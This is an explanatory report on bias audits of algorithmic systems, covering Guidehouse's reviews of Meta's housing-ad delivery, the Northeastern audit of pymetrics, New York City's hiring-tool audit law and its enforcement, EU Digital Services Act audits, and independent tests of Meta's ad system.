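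Guidehouse then estimated how much the fault could have affected coverage. As a worst case, it assumed that every ad with a sample of fewer than 385 users had exceeded both thresholds. Under that assumption, coverage fell by at most 0.04 percentage points. Meta had sampling data for only 38 of the period's 122 days, so Guidehouse scaled the effect up to the full period and got 0.13 points. Meta's narrowest margin above a target was 1.2 points, so the fault probably didn't change the result.

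The cut-off of 385 is less demanding than it looks. It is the standard sample size for estimating a share to within five points either way:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

But one of the thresholds is also 5%, so a sample of that size could misjudge the audience by as much as the variance Meta is trying to detect. Errors in an ad's daily samples partly cancel out over a longer run, and the synthetic tests suggest that small samples lower coverage more often than they raise it, but 385 users is still a weak basis for judging a single ad.

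Privacy noise has a similar effect on single ads. In the 30 runs, the measured variance of one invented ad ranged from 1.56% to 10.79%, though nothing about the ad had changed. It met both thresholds in some runs and neither in others. Across all ads the noise mostly cancelled out, lowering coverage by about a percentage point on average. Guidehouse concluded that the noise hadn't helped Meta in the real data either, because more ads were just below each threshold than just above it, so noise would push more ads out of compliance than into it.

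Meta assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. Guidehouse also tested a 60% cutoff, and coverage at the 5% variance threshold was 62.3%, compared with 60.3% in Meta's runs. But only Meta's runs included privacy noise. Without noise, Guidehouse had got 61.6% at the 50% cutoff, so the higher cutoff accounts for about 0.7 points of the two-point difference and noise for the other 1.3.

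These tests show that Meta's code follows the agreed method, but not that the method gives the right answer for real people. Guidehouse modelled the variance of its invented ads on figures that Meta had reported for the previous period. It also assigned ZIP codes by population, without regard to race. The data therefore couldn't show how often the inference gets a real user's race wrong. Such errors can hide part of a gap, as the mislabelled applicants did in the hiring example.

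The review also doesn't show how much of the 81.3% is due to the new system. Guidehouse gives no figure for what coverage would have been without it. The rising targets suggest that Meta expected to improve during 2023, but they set a level of coverage rather than an amount of improvement. Outsiders have since run their own experiments on Meta's ad delivery, including those in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

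### Later reviews and the end of oversight

Meta met all its targets in the next two periods, and Guidehouse's figures again matched to 0.0 points. For ads that appeared at least 300 times, coverage was as follows:

| | Target | Sept.–Dec. 2023 | Jan.–April 2024 | May–Aug. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
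| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

In the *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* of June 2024, Guidehouse reported that Meta's calculation had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also tagged as another type, such as credit. Guidehouse recalculated coverage with these ads included, and Meta still met every target. This finding was more useful than the matching percentages, because recalculating ratios from the remaining ads can't reveal that others are missing. Guidehouse also confirmed that Meta had replaced the faulty sampling software on 16 January 2024. Since then, more than 99.9% of samples had reached at least 75% of the requested size.

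In the *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* of October 2024, Guidehouse qualified its earlier conclusion about privacy noise. When noise pushes a group's count of impressions below zero, Meta sets the count to zero. For ads that few people saw, this can lower the measured variance and so raise coverage. Guidehouse accepted the practice as consistent with the settlement's definition of an impression and with the literature on privacy noise. That is a good reason to call the practice compliant, but readers can't tell from it how much the practice raises coverage.

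The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, which dates from January 2025, lists five reviews, the last of which Guidehouse revised on 19 December 2024. The settlement's term included five more full reporting periods, but no reviews of them appear to be public. Under the settlement, the reviewer reports to the Department and Meta, so outsiders saw the earlier reviews only because the Department posted them.

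Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and Meta's duties lasted only for the settlement's term. There seems to be no public account of whether the two sides extended the term or whether Meta still runs the system in the same form. As of its last docket update, in November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no court filing after January 2023. That suggests neither side had brought a dispute to the judge by then, but it isn't evidence that Meta kept meeting its targets, because the reviews didn't go to the court.

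### The Northeastern audit of pymetrics

Pymetrics invited the audit, and its contract with Northeastern dates from March 2020. The researchers did the work that summer and published the results twice. The four auditors alone wrote the first report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues). *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), a 2021 academic conference paper, has eight authors, including four pymetrics employees.

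The audit concerned only Pymetrics's promise to test every hiring model for compliance with the four-fifths rule before an employer could use it, and to retrain or abandon any model that failed. Pymetrics tested each model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players of its games who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group. To pass, a model needed a lowest impact ratio of at least 0.8 at two pass marks, one that half of the players would reach and one that only the top 30% would.

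Pymetrics gave the auditors its source code and internal manuals. It also gave them eight of the digital notebooks in which its data scientists build models. One was a blank template, and seven came from completed projects for employers, including one with its full data. The auditors worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided, and they watched an employee build and release a model. They investigated five questions:

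| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the company describes? | Yes, for five racial and ethnic groups and for men and women |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No, only the fairness test uses them |
| Can a dishonest client get a biased model past the test? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Are there safeguards against careless or dishonest staff? | Yes, but they depend on people |
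| Does the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the test? | One step affects groups differently, but not enough to matter |

For the third question, the auditors imagined an employer who supplies rigged training data, for example by having one person play the games 50 times and presenting the results as those of 50 employees. The auditors fed the software manipulated data, but every path through the code still led to the fairness test. The software either found no model that passed or found one that passed despite the bad data.

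The answer to the fourth question was less reassuring, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the fairness test and releasing the model. The system that received finished models didn't repeat the test either. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist who reviewed the work. Wilson and colleagues said that, in their opinion, this gave reasonable protection, since a data scientist would need an accomplice to cheat.

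The data problem concerned applicants who hadn't finished all the games. Pymetrics filled each gap with the median result. The auditors found that this affected some demographic groups more than others, but concluded that it had no substantive effect on the fairness test.

### What the audit left out

Before the work began, the auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or the groups to which pymetrics applied it. They also agreed not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women, on the ground that the EEOC didn't treat them as protected categories. A model can disadvantage such a group and still pass. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups take the test, and the model recommends 60 white women, 60 Black men, 40 white men and 40 Black women. Each race and each sex has a selection rate of 50%, so the impact ratios for race and sex are both 1, but the model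 recommends Black women only two-thirds as often as white women.

The auditors also didn't examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists. This is a large omission for employers, because the legal defence for a tool with a disparate impact is that it is job-related. An employer therefore can't rely on the audit as a general certificate for the product.

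The auditors left out pymetrics' yearly check of its models against the people who had actually applied, which in hindsight was the most important omission. The bias group contained equal numbers from each group, drawn from past players, and the applicants for a given job may differ from them in ways that affect their results. A model could, for example, have an impact ratio of 0.9 on the bias group and 0.7 on the applicants for a warehouse job. Bommasani and colleagues later studied the applicants for each position and found disparities for some. Their finding doesn't contradict the Northeastern audit, which established that pymetrics ran the test it said it ran.

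In their summary, however, Wilson and colleagues went further, writing that the company's process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". That is true for the bias group, but an employer who reads only that sentence could easily think it is about applicants. The summary does refer readers to the audit's limits.

### Payment and scope

An auditor paid by the company it reviews has a reason to please that company. The Northeastern team raised this objection about their own audit, writing that payment would cause "legitimate concerns about our objectivity". They accepted payment because they didn't want to set a precedent of free audits. They argued that if only unpaid work counted as objective, few academics or journalists could afford to do it, and graduate students would end up working for free.

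Their safeguards went well beyond common practice. Pymetrics paid in advance, and it paid the university instead of the auditors personally. The auditors kept their tests undisclosed and had the right to publish, but they had to give the company 30 days to fix any problem before making it public. *Algorithm Audits*, a page on lead auditor Wilson's website, includes the contract, the budget and an agreement in which Wilson promised not to work for pymetrics's competitors.

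The wish to be hired again probably matters less to professors with permanent jobs than to a consulting firm. A harder problem is that pymetrics chose to be audited. A company that expected to fail would be less likely to invite auditors in, so a pass is weaker evidence than if the auditors had picked the company. The auditors also assumed good faith. Pymetrics drew the random sample of projects, and the live demonstration was the auditors' only independent way to confirm that the code they saw was the code in use.

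Pymetrics employees are co-authors of the conference paper, but this was probably less of a problem than it looks. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the methods or results of the audit. Readers who doubt this can turn to the auditors' own report, although at the company's request the auditors removed its section on how pymetrics trains its models. The joint paper is less independent, but it does describe the training, in a form the company was willing to release.

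Guidehouse reviewed Meta because a settlement required it, and the Department could reject the reviewer. But Guidehouse repeated the work every four months for years at Meta's expense, which gives a firm more reason to stay on good terms with its client than a single grant does. The settlement's rules for choosing a reviewer covered a candidate's past work for Meta but not work it might hope to get later.

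Both reviewers published findings that their client would probably have preferred to keep quiet. Guidehouse disclosed the faulty samples and the missing ads, and the Northeastern team disclosed that an employee could release an untested model. So there is little sign that payment led either of them to hide what they found. The limits on what they could examine affected the results more. Guidehouse's task was to verify compliance with metrics that Meta and the Department had already agreed on. When it found that coverage depended on the race inference, it had only to decide whether Meta's setting was reasonable, not which setting gave the most accurate results.

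A review may also cover only some of a company's products. Inman's *Facebook announces new system to avoid housing ad discrimination* (2023) reports that Meta said in January 2023 it would extend the Variance Reduction System to ads for jobs and credit. Guidehouse's targets and reviews concern only housing ads, so its findings are not evidence of how evenly Meta delivers job ads.

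## Audits that the law requires

Guidehouse's reviews of Meta resulted from a single lawsuit, but New York City requires similar reviews by law. Employers there may not screen applicants with certain automated tools unless an outside auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The European Union requires the largest online platforms to pay for an audit every year. Both laws let the company choose the auditor. In New York, the company also makes the initial decision about whether the law applies to it.

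### Which tools New York's law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, classify or make recommendations about job applicants or employees up for promotion. The law covers this software only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, did not settle the meaning of that phrase until April 2023, and it began enforcement that July.

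Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. This excludes many uses of hiring software. Suppose an employer hires by a formula that gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 40% to an interview and 20% to a work sample. The score may well decide who gets the job, but it doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit. DCWP's first draft would also have covered employers who used a tool to "modify" a human conclusion, but the final rule dropped that word.

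The job must be linked to an office in the city, and the person must have applied for a specific position. Software that searches a résumé database for people to invite to apply is therefore exempt, as DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms.

The law doesn't require employers to register their tools or explain why they think they don't need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that its managers give the tool too little weight for the law to apply.

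### Who audits, and with what data

The law requires an "independent auditor", which under DCWP's rule excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a significant financial interest in either. The company can still choose and pay the auditor, as in a paid review, and the auditor doesn't need the city's approval. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool and organise the data for it, but the employers who use the tool remain legally responsible.

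Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool scored or selected real people. The records may combine several employers and different kinds of jobs, which can hide a gap at one employer or in one kind of job. An employer may rely on other employers' records only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool before. It may also limit the data to certain regions or periods, but the audit should then explain why.

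An auditor who has too few records for a "statistically significant" audit may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set any requirements for test data. The summary only has to include the auditor's reason for using test data and the source of the data.

The city also forbids auditors from using inferred race, so they can count only people whose race and sex are on record. This avoids mislabelling but excludes applicants who decline to answer from the calculation, and the summary reports only how many there were.

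### What the auditor must calculate

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of sex and racial or ethnic group. The Northeastern audit of pymetrics did not include such combinations. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and then the share of each group that scored above it. This share is the group's scoring rate under the rule, and the impact ratio compares scoring rates instead of selection rates.

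DCWP had first proposed comparing average scores. Averages can be close even when the two groups' scores hardly overlap. If nearly everyone in one group scores about 75 and nearly everyone in an equally large group scores about 70, the ratio of the averages is about 0.93, even though almost everyone above the median is in the first group.

The median has a weakness too, because employers rarely interview exactly the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median. The required calculation gives an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

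The employer must publish the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group on its website. It must also publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still include the group's numbers.

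Publishing the counts lets readers check the arithmetic. For example, the invented sample audit in DCWP's rule contains an error. Its table by race shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, for an impact ratio of 0.97. In the table that splits the same applicants by both race and sex, the Hispanic men and women add up to 172 selected out of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84. All the other groups add up correctly. Readers could not have found a similar error in Airbnb's ten percentages.

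The same example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selects seven. Their impact ratio is 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. If the tool selected one more, the ratio would be 0.90. A significance test would help readers see that such a figure is weak evidence, but the rule doesn't require one.

The law sets no pass mark, and DCWP confirms that it requires no specific action after an audit, so even a very bad result does not require an employer to stop using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a separate city commission handles discrimination claims. DCWP can impose penalties only for a missing audit, a missing summary or a failure to notify applicants. The penalty is up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for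 a year could owe at most about $547,000 for the missing audit.

The city may have to amend its law's definition of racial groups because of the EEOC's decisions of December 2026. The law defines these groups as the categories "required to be reported" in the annual federal staffing report, which the agency has just dropped. The definition of the impact ratio is less likely to need changing, because it comes from the city's own rule.

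### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits*, a June 2025 paper by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, analysed every audit under the law that the team could find up to early November 2024. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has called for stricter standards for hiring tools, but the team published its data and code, so critics can check the results.

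The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. It found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report may cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published a report, while an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, and some of the companies may not hire in New York, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure violations. Wright and colleagues, whose earlier search found just 13 reports, called the situation "null compliance" because employers have so much latitude to decide whether the law covers them that a missing audit doesn't show whether they are complying.

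Some of the audits were also hard to track. Employers replaced the 2023 version with the 2024 one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team saved a copy. The team found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool that stays in use.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios concerned race, alone or combined with sex. The 53% is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of ratios exceeded 0.8, because a full audit contains up to 23 ratios. If each had a 4% chance of being low, independently of the others, 61% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small groups, so 53% isn't the share of biased tools. In 41% of the low results, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths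 of the white group's. The others showed no clear pattern.

The researchers found many gaps and errors in the reports:

| Problem | How common |
|---|---|
| No date on which the employer began using the tool, though the law requires it | 86% of audits |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No job or position named (the law doesn't require this) | 62% of audits |
| An impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
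| Test data instead of real applicants | 16% of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% of reports |

An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the rule divides by the highest rate. Auditors evidently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. That choice can change the ratio considerably. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the last group's ratio is 0.75 when the auditor divides by the highest rate and 0.90 with the second highest.

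Some audits used test data unconnected to any applicant. One used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Such audits do not measure how the tool treats people. Other audits used real records, but the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from HireVue seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses. The law allows employers to share data, so someone who looks up JetBlue's audit may learn little about hiring at JetBlue.

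Missing answers about race and sex were nearly as common as missing dates, and they matter more. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far they could move each ratio. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and the race of another *x* applicants is unknown, then the group's true selection rate must satisfy

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

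In DCWP's example audit, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, and another 250 applicants are in an unknown category. The selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 27%, if all 250 are Black and the tool rejected them, or as high as 66%, if all 250 are Black and it selected them. If the white rate stays the same, the impact ratio for Black applicants, which the table gives as 0.84, could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

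In the real audits that disclosed how many answers were missing, 70% of the ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that these extremes are unlikely. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. They recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate for people who didn't answer, which would narrow the range with almost no extra work. If the tool in the model audit had selected 120 of the 250 unknown applicants, the range for Black applicants would shrink to between 0.63 and 1.10.

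Companies sometimes claimed far more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even where the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed anything.

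### How the city has enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

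The 17 are possible violations that no tribunal has ruled on, and one company may account for several. All 32 companies came from Cornell University and ACLU lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review could show how many employers should have published one but hadn't.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line. Three quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling may not produce many more complaints, because an employer that ignores the audit requirement may also not tell applicants that it uses a tool. According to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), DCWP also had an arrangement for technical help from the city's technology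 office but didn't use it consistently.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and review the audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Because an agency that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them, DCWP's lack of evidence is only weak support for its claim about compliance.

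Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. In a speech around the start of October, Levine stressed enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

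Enforcement of the audit law itself shows less sign of change. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still carried a notice that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023 and mentioned no enforcement action since.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an outside audit every year at their own expense. The auditors check whether a platform has met its duties under the Act, and their reports go to the European Commission, which can take action against the platform.

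*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. It looks at how auditors checked whether the platforms followed the rules on recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees. Platforms must explain these systems and give users some control over them. The paper also covers the bans on showing minors ads based on profiling and on targeting ads with sensitive personal data.

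The auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checks other than audits of financial accounts. Its methods come from financial auditing. Auditors can inspect documents and samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties, or repeat a procedure to see whether it works as documented. These methods suit an accounting control, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today. They suit a recommender system less well, because it responds to each user and keeps changing. An auditor can read the policy on offering a feed without profiling and confirm that the setting exists, but can learn whether it works only by looking at what users receive.

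Solarova and colleagues found that auditors' methods varied significantly between platforms, although the legal requirements were identical, and that the checks of AI systems lacked technical depth. They cite another study that shows the danger of relying on a platform's own account. In that study, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that an explanation appeared would have found nothing wrong. The researchers propose adding black-box tests with simulated users.

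These audits hardly measure fairness between groups. None of the rules that the researchers studied involves comparing outcomes by race or sex, so a platform could comply with all of them and still show job ads mainly to men. The Act requires platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, and auditors must check those assessments. But it prescribes no measure comparable to the impact ratio. Under the Commission's audit rules, evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and the rest is left largely to the auditor's judgment. A favourable audit under the Act therefore can't refute an outside test that finds unequal ad delivery.

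### Newer laws on hiring tools

Connecticut and Illinois have chosen not to copy New York's audits. Cunningham and Witt report that Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about automated tools but not to audit them. Courts may still consider an employer's own bias testing when they decide a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test. Illinois has prohibited the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026, whereas New York's audit law only requires employers to publish the figures.

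The EU's AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk. Providers must examine the data they use to build and test these tools, looking for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take steps to reduce any they find. They assess their own compliance without an outside auditor, and they must give the technical file to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. The Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or a threshold. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on bias to give providers more detailed guidance. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act had postponed the high-risk duties, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools.

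## Outside tests without the company's help

Anyone with an advertising account can test how Meta delivers housing ads. Imana and colleagues, from Princeton and the University of Southern California, used only the tools that Meta offers every advertiser and spent at most $1,440 on ads for their main experiment. This was the first independent test of Meta's Variance Reduction System on real ads. The results supported Meta's and Guidehouse's reports that the system makes the people who see a housing ad more closely resemble the audience the advertiser picked. But the ads also reached fewer people with the system on, and the team argues that the settlement uses the wrong measure.

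### The same ad with and without the system

The researchers needed pairs of ads that differed only in whether Meta applied its system. They inferred from public statements by Meta and the Justice Department that Meta applies it to any ad the advertiser labels as a housing ad, and their results support this. So they ran each ad twice, once with the label and once without. They used ads for things other than housing, which Meta seems to let advertisers label as housing ads, because Meta requires the label on real housing ads and may reject one that lacks it.

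They chose six ads whose audiences were likely to be uneven without the system. One was for a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women, and one was for golf, which is stereotypically associated with white men. Two advertised universities, a field where earlier research had found biased ad delivery, and two advertised insurance and financial products. Ads with uneven audiences make a correction easier to detect, but they don't represent typical housing ads.

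To build the audiences, the team drew lists of 30,000 people from North Carolina's public voter records, which give each voter's race and sex. Each list had 7,500 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The team uploaded the lists, and Meta matched the names to user accounts. Meta tells advertisers the sex and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers therefore took Black voters only from some of the state's media markets and white voters only from the others, so that each viewer's location revealed their race.

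The North Carolina test fills part of the gap that Guidehouse left by testing with invented users. Meta still steered the ads by estimated race, but the researchers measured the outcome by the race listed in voter records.

Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and appeared about 1,500 times on average. Every ad appeared at least 1,100 times, well above the settlement's minimum of 300. The two copies of an ad went to separate lists so they wouldn't bid against each other for the same people. With six ads, three sets of audiences, and separate runs for race and sex, the team had 36 pairs.

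### Meta's claim held up

Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. If the system did nothing, each pair would be as likely to get worse as to get better, and all 18 would improve by luck about once in 260,000 attempts. The pairs come from only six ads, so they aren't fully independent, but luck still isn't a plausible explanation.

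The system had less variance to correct by sex. Without the system, variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs, or 83%. The settlement's targets at that threshold are 78.3% for ads shown at least 300 times and 84.5% for those shown at least 1,000 times. Eighteen pairs are far too few to estimate coverage across Meta's housing ads, but the uncorrected ads beat the lower target and came close to the higher one, so meeting a target doesn't show that the system achieved much.

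The test ads also did better on race than the real housing ads in Guidehouse's reviews, nearly a fifth of which exceeded the 10% threshold. This may be partly because the team counted only two racial groups, while Meta counts four. The way the team estimated its baseline probably helped too.

### The estimated baseline and other limits

Meta's baseline is the makeup of an ad's eligible audience, which it calculates from viewing records that outsiders can't see. Imana and colleagues instead used the average result of all the ads they ran with the system on. That average was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female.

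The method is somewhat circular. If Meta's system had steered every ad to an audience that was 60% Black when the right share was 43%, the researchers would have taken 60% as their baseline and recorded almost no variance. They acknowledge that they assumed the system works as intended, and that their estimate ignores the variance the settlement permits and the privacy noise Meta adds.

The team also estimated the baseline a second way. Meta reports roughly how many accounts it has matched to an uploaded list, so the team uploaded each group's list separately. Black voters made up 43% of the matched accounts and men 45%, which explains why a balanced list of names didn't produce a balanced audience. These shares are close to the averages from the ads, so a large error in the baseline is unlikely. A small one is still possible, because the match counts are midpoints of ranges and don't reflect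 how often people use Facebook.

Other weaknesses come from Meta's control over who sees each ad. The copies of an ad went to different people, so one copy may have faced stiffer competition from other advertisers. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, a 2025 paper on Meta's testing tools, points out that every setting in a campaign can influence which users see it. For example, if the advertiser lets Meta choose where an ad appears, one version may run mostly on Instagram and the other mostly on Facebook. The researchers therefore ran their ads only in the Facebook news feed.

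Imana and colleagues also skipped a check that earlier teams had made, because it would have doubled the cost. Those teams repeated each test with the media markets swapped, drawing Black voters from the places where they had first drawn white voters, and vice versa. This guards against mistaking a difference between places for a difference between races. Imana and colleagues noted that earlier work had found similar results either way.

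A day is also a short test for a system that takes a few hours to start working. In a real campaign that runs for weeks, the system has much longer to correct the audience, and its effects on cost may differ too.

### Ads labelled as jobs or credit

Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job and credit ads performed less well. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Meta, 2023) describes a system that measures an ad's audience and works to narrow the difference throughout the campaign. To test whether it did this for job and credit ads, Imana and colleagues reran the hair-product ad with those labels, on three audiences for each label.

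With only two racial groups, variance is simply the distance between the Black share of the audience and the Black share of the baseline, here 42%:

| Label on the ad | Share shown to Black users | Variance by race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |

The job and credit labels made little difference, and variance stayed above 10% in every run. This finding depends less on the estimated baseline than the main result does, because Meta delivered the same ad to a very different audience once it had a housing label, whatever the right share of Black users was.

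The evidence is still thin because it comes from a single ad, which wasn't for a job or a loan. Meta also hadn't promised to meet the housing targets for other kinds of ads, and it has published no targets for jobs and credit, so it may tolerate more variance there. But an employer who read that Meta had extended the system to job ads would reasonably have expected more than this.

### Fewer people for the same money

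Meta holds an auction each time a user could see an ad, and the competing ad with the highest total value appears:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Meta's software usually sets the bid as well, within the advertiser's budget, and the Variance Reduction System raises or lowers that bid. The software that makes these adjustments doesn't receive anyone's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to bring the audience closer to the baseline.

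Suppose an ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.1, and Meta expects 3% of men and 1% of women to click on it. Its total value is 0.4 for a man and 0.2 for a woman. If the best rival ad scores 0.3, only men will see it. Multiplying the bid for women by 2.5 raises the value to 0.35, which wins the auction but may cost the advertiser more. Lowering the bid for men also reduces variance once some women see the ad, but it doesn't show the ad to any more women.

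In the 36 pairs, switching the system on reduced an ad's reach by 9.8% on average and made reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. These are almost the same finding, because the budget was fixed. If $20 reaches 9.8% fewer people, the cost per person rises by 10.9%. The difference between 10.9% and 12% presumably comes from how the team averaged the pairs.

Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The researchers looked for it in the six pairs for the hair product, three on race and three on sex. In four, the ad reached fewer people in both groups (women and men, or Black and white users). In a fifth, it reached far fewer people in one group without a matching gain in the other. The researchers later corrected miscalculated figures for men in this part of the study and say the error didn't affect the conclusions. These six pairs,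 all for one ad, show that levelling down can happen but not how common it is among housing ads.

The team tested whether a simpler method could avoid the extra cost. It split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The split campaigns nearly always reached more people in each racial group and of each sex than one $20 campaign under Meta's system. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, but the result suggests that Meta could reduce variance at a lower cost.

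Few advertisers could do this on their own. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a paper on the same method, notes that US platforms don't allow advertisers to target housing, credit or job ads by demographic group. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using its estimates of race. The North Carolina team had the voter records, so its test doesn't show how well the method works when some of Meta's estimates are wrong.

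### What the settlement's measure leaves out

A housing ad helps someone only if that person sees it, and seeing it a tenth time adds little. Yet the settlement's formula uses impressions rather than reach, the number of people who see the ad. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half male and half female, the variance is zero when calculated from impressions. It would be 49% when calculated from reach, because only one of the 101 people who saw the ad is a woman. The example is extreme, but the formula would not detect a milder version either.

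Because the targets give every ad the same weight, the 19% of ads that may exceed the 10% threshold for race could be the ones with the most impressions. To estimate how many impressions that would leave uncovered, the researchers needed to know how impressions are spread across ads. Meta doesn't publish this for housing ads, so they used a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, which had about 1.3 billion impressions in total.

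| Ads that miss the threshold | Share of impressions if Meta exempts ads at random | Share of impressions if it exempts the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (race, variance up to 10%) | 19% | 79% |
| 39% (race, variance up to 5%) | 39% | 90% |

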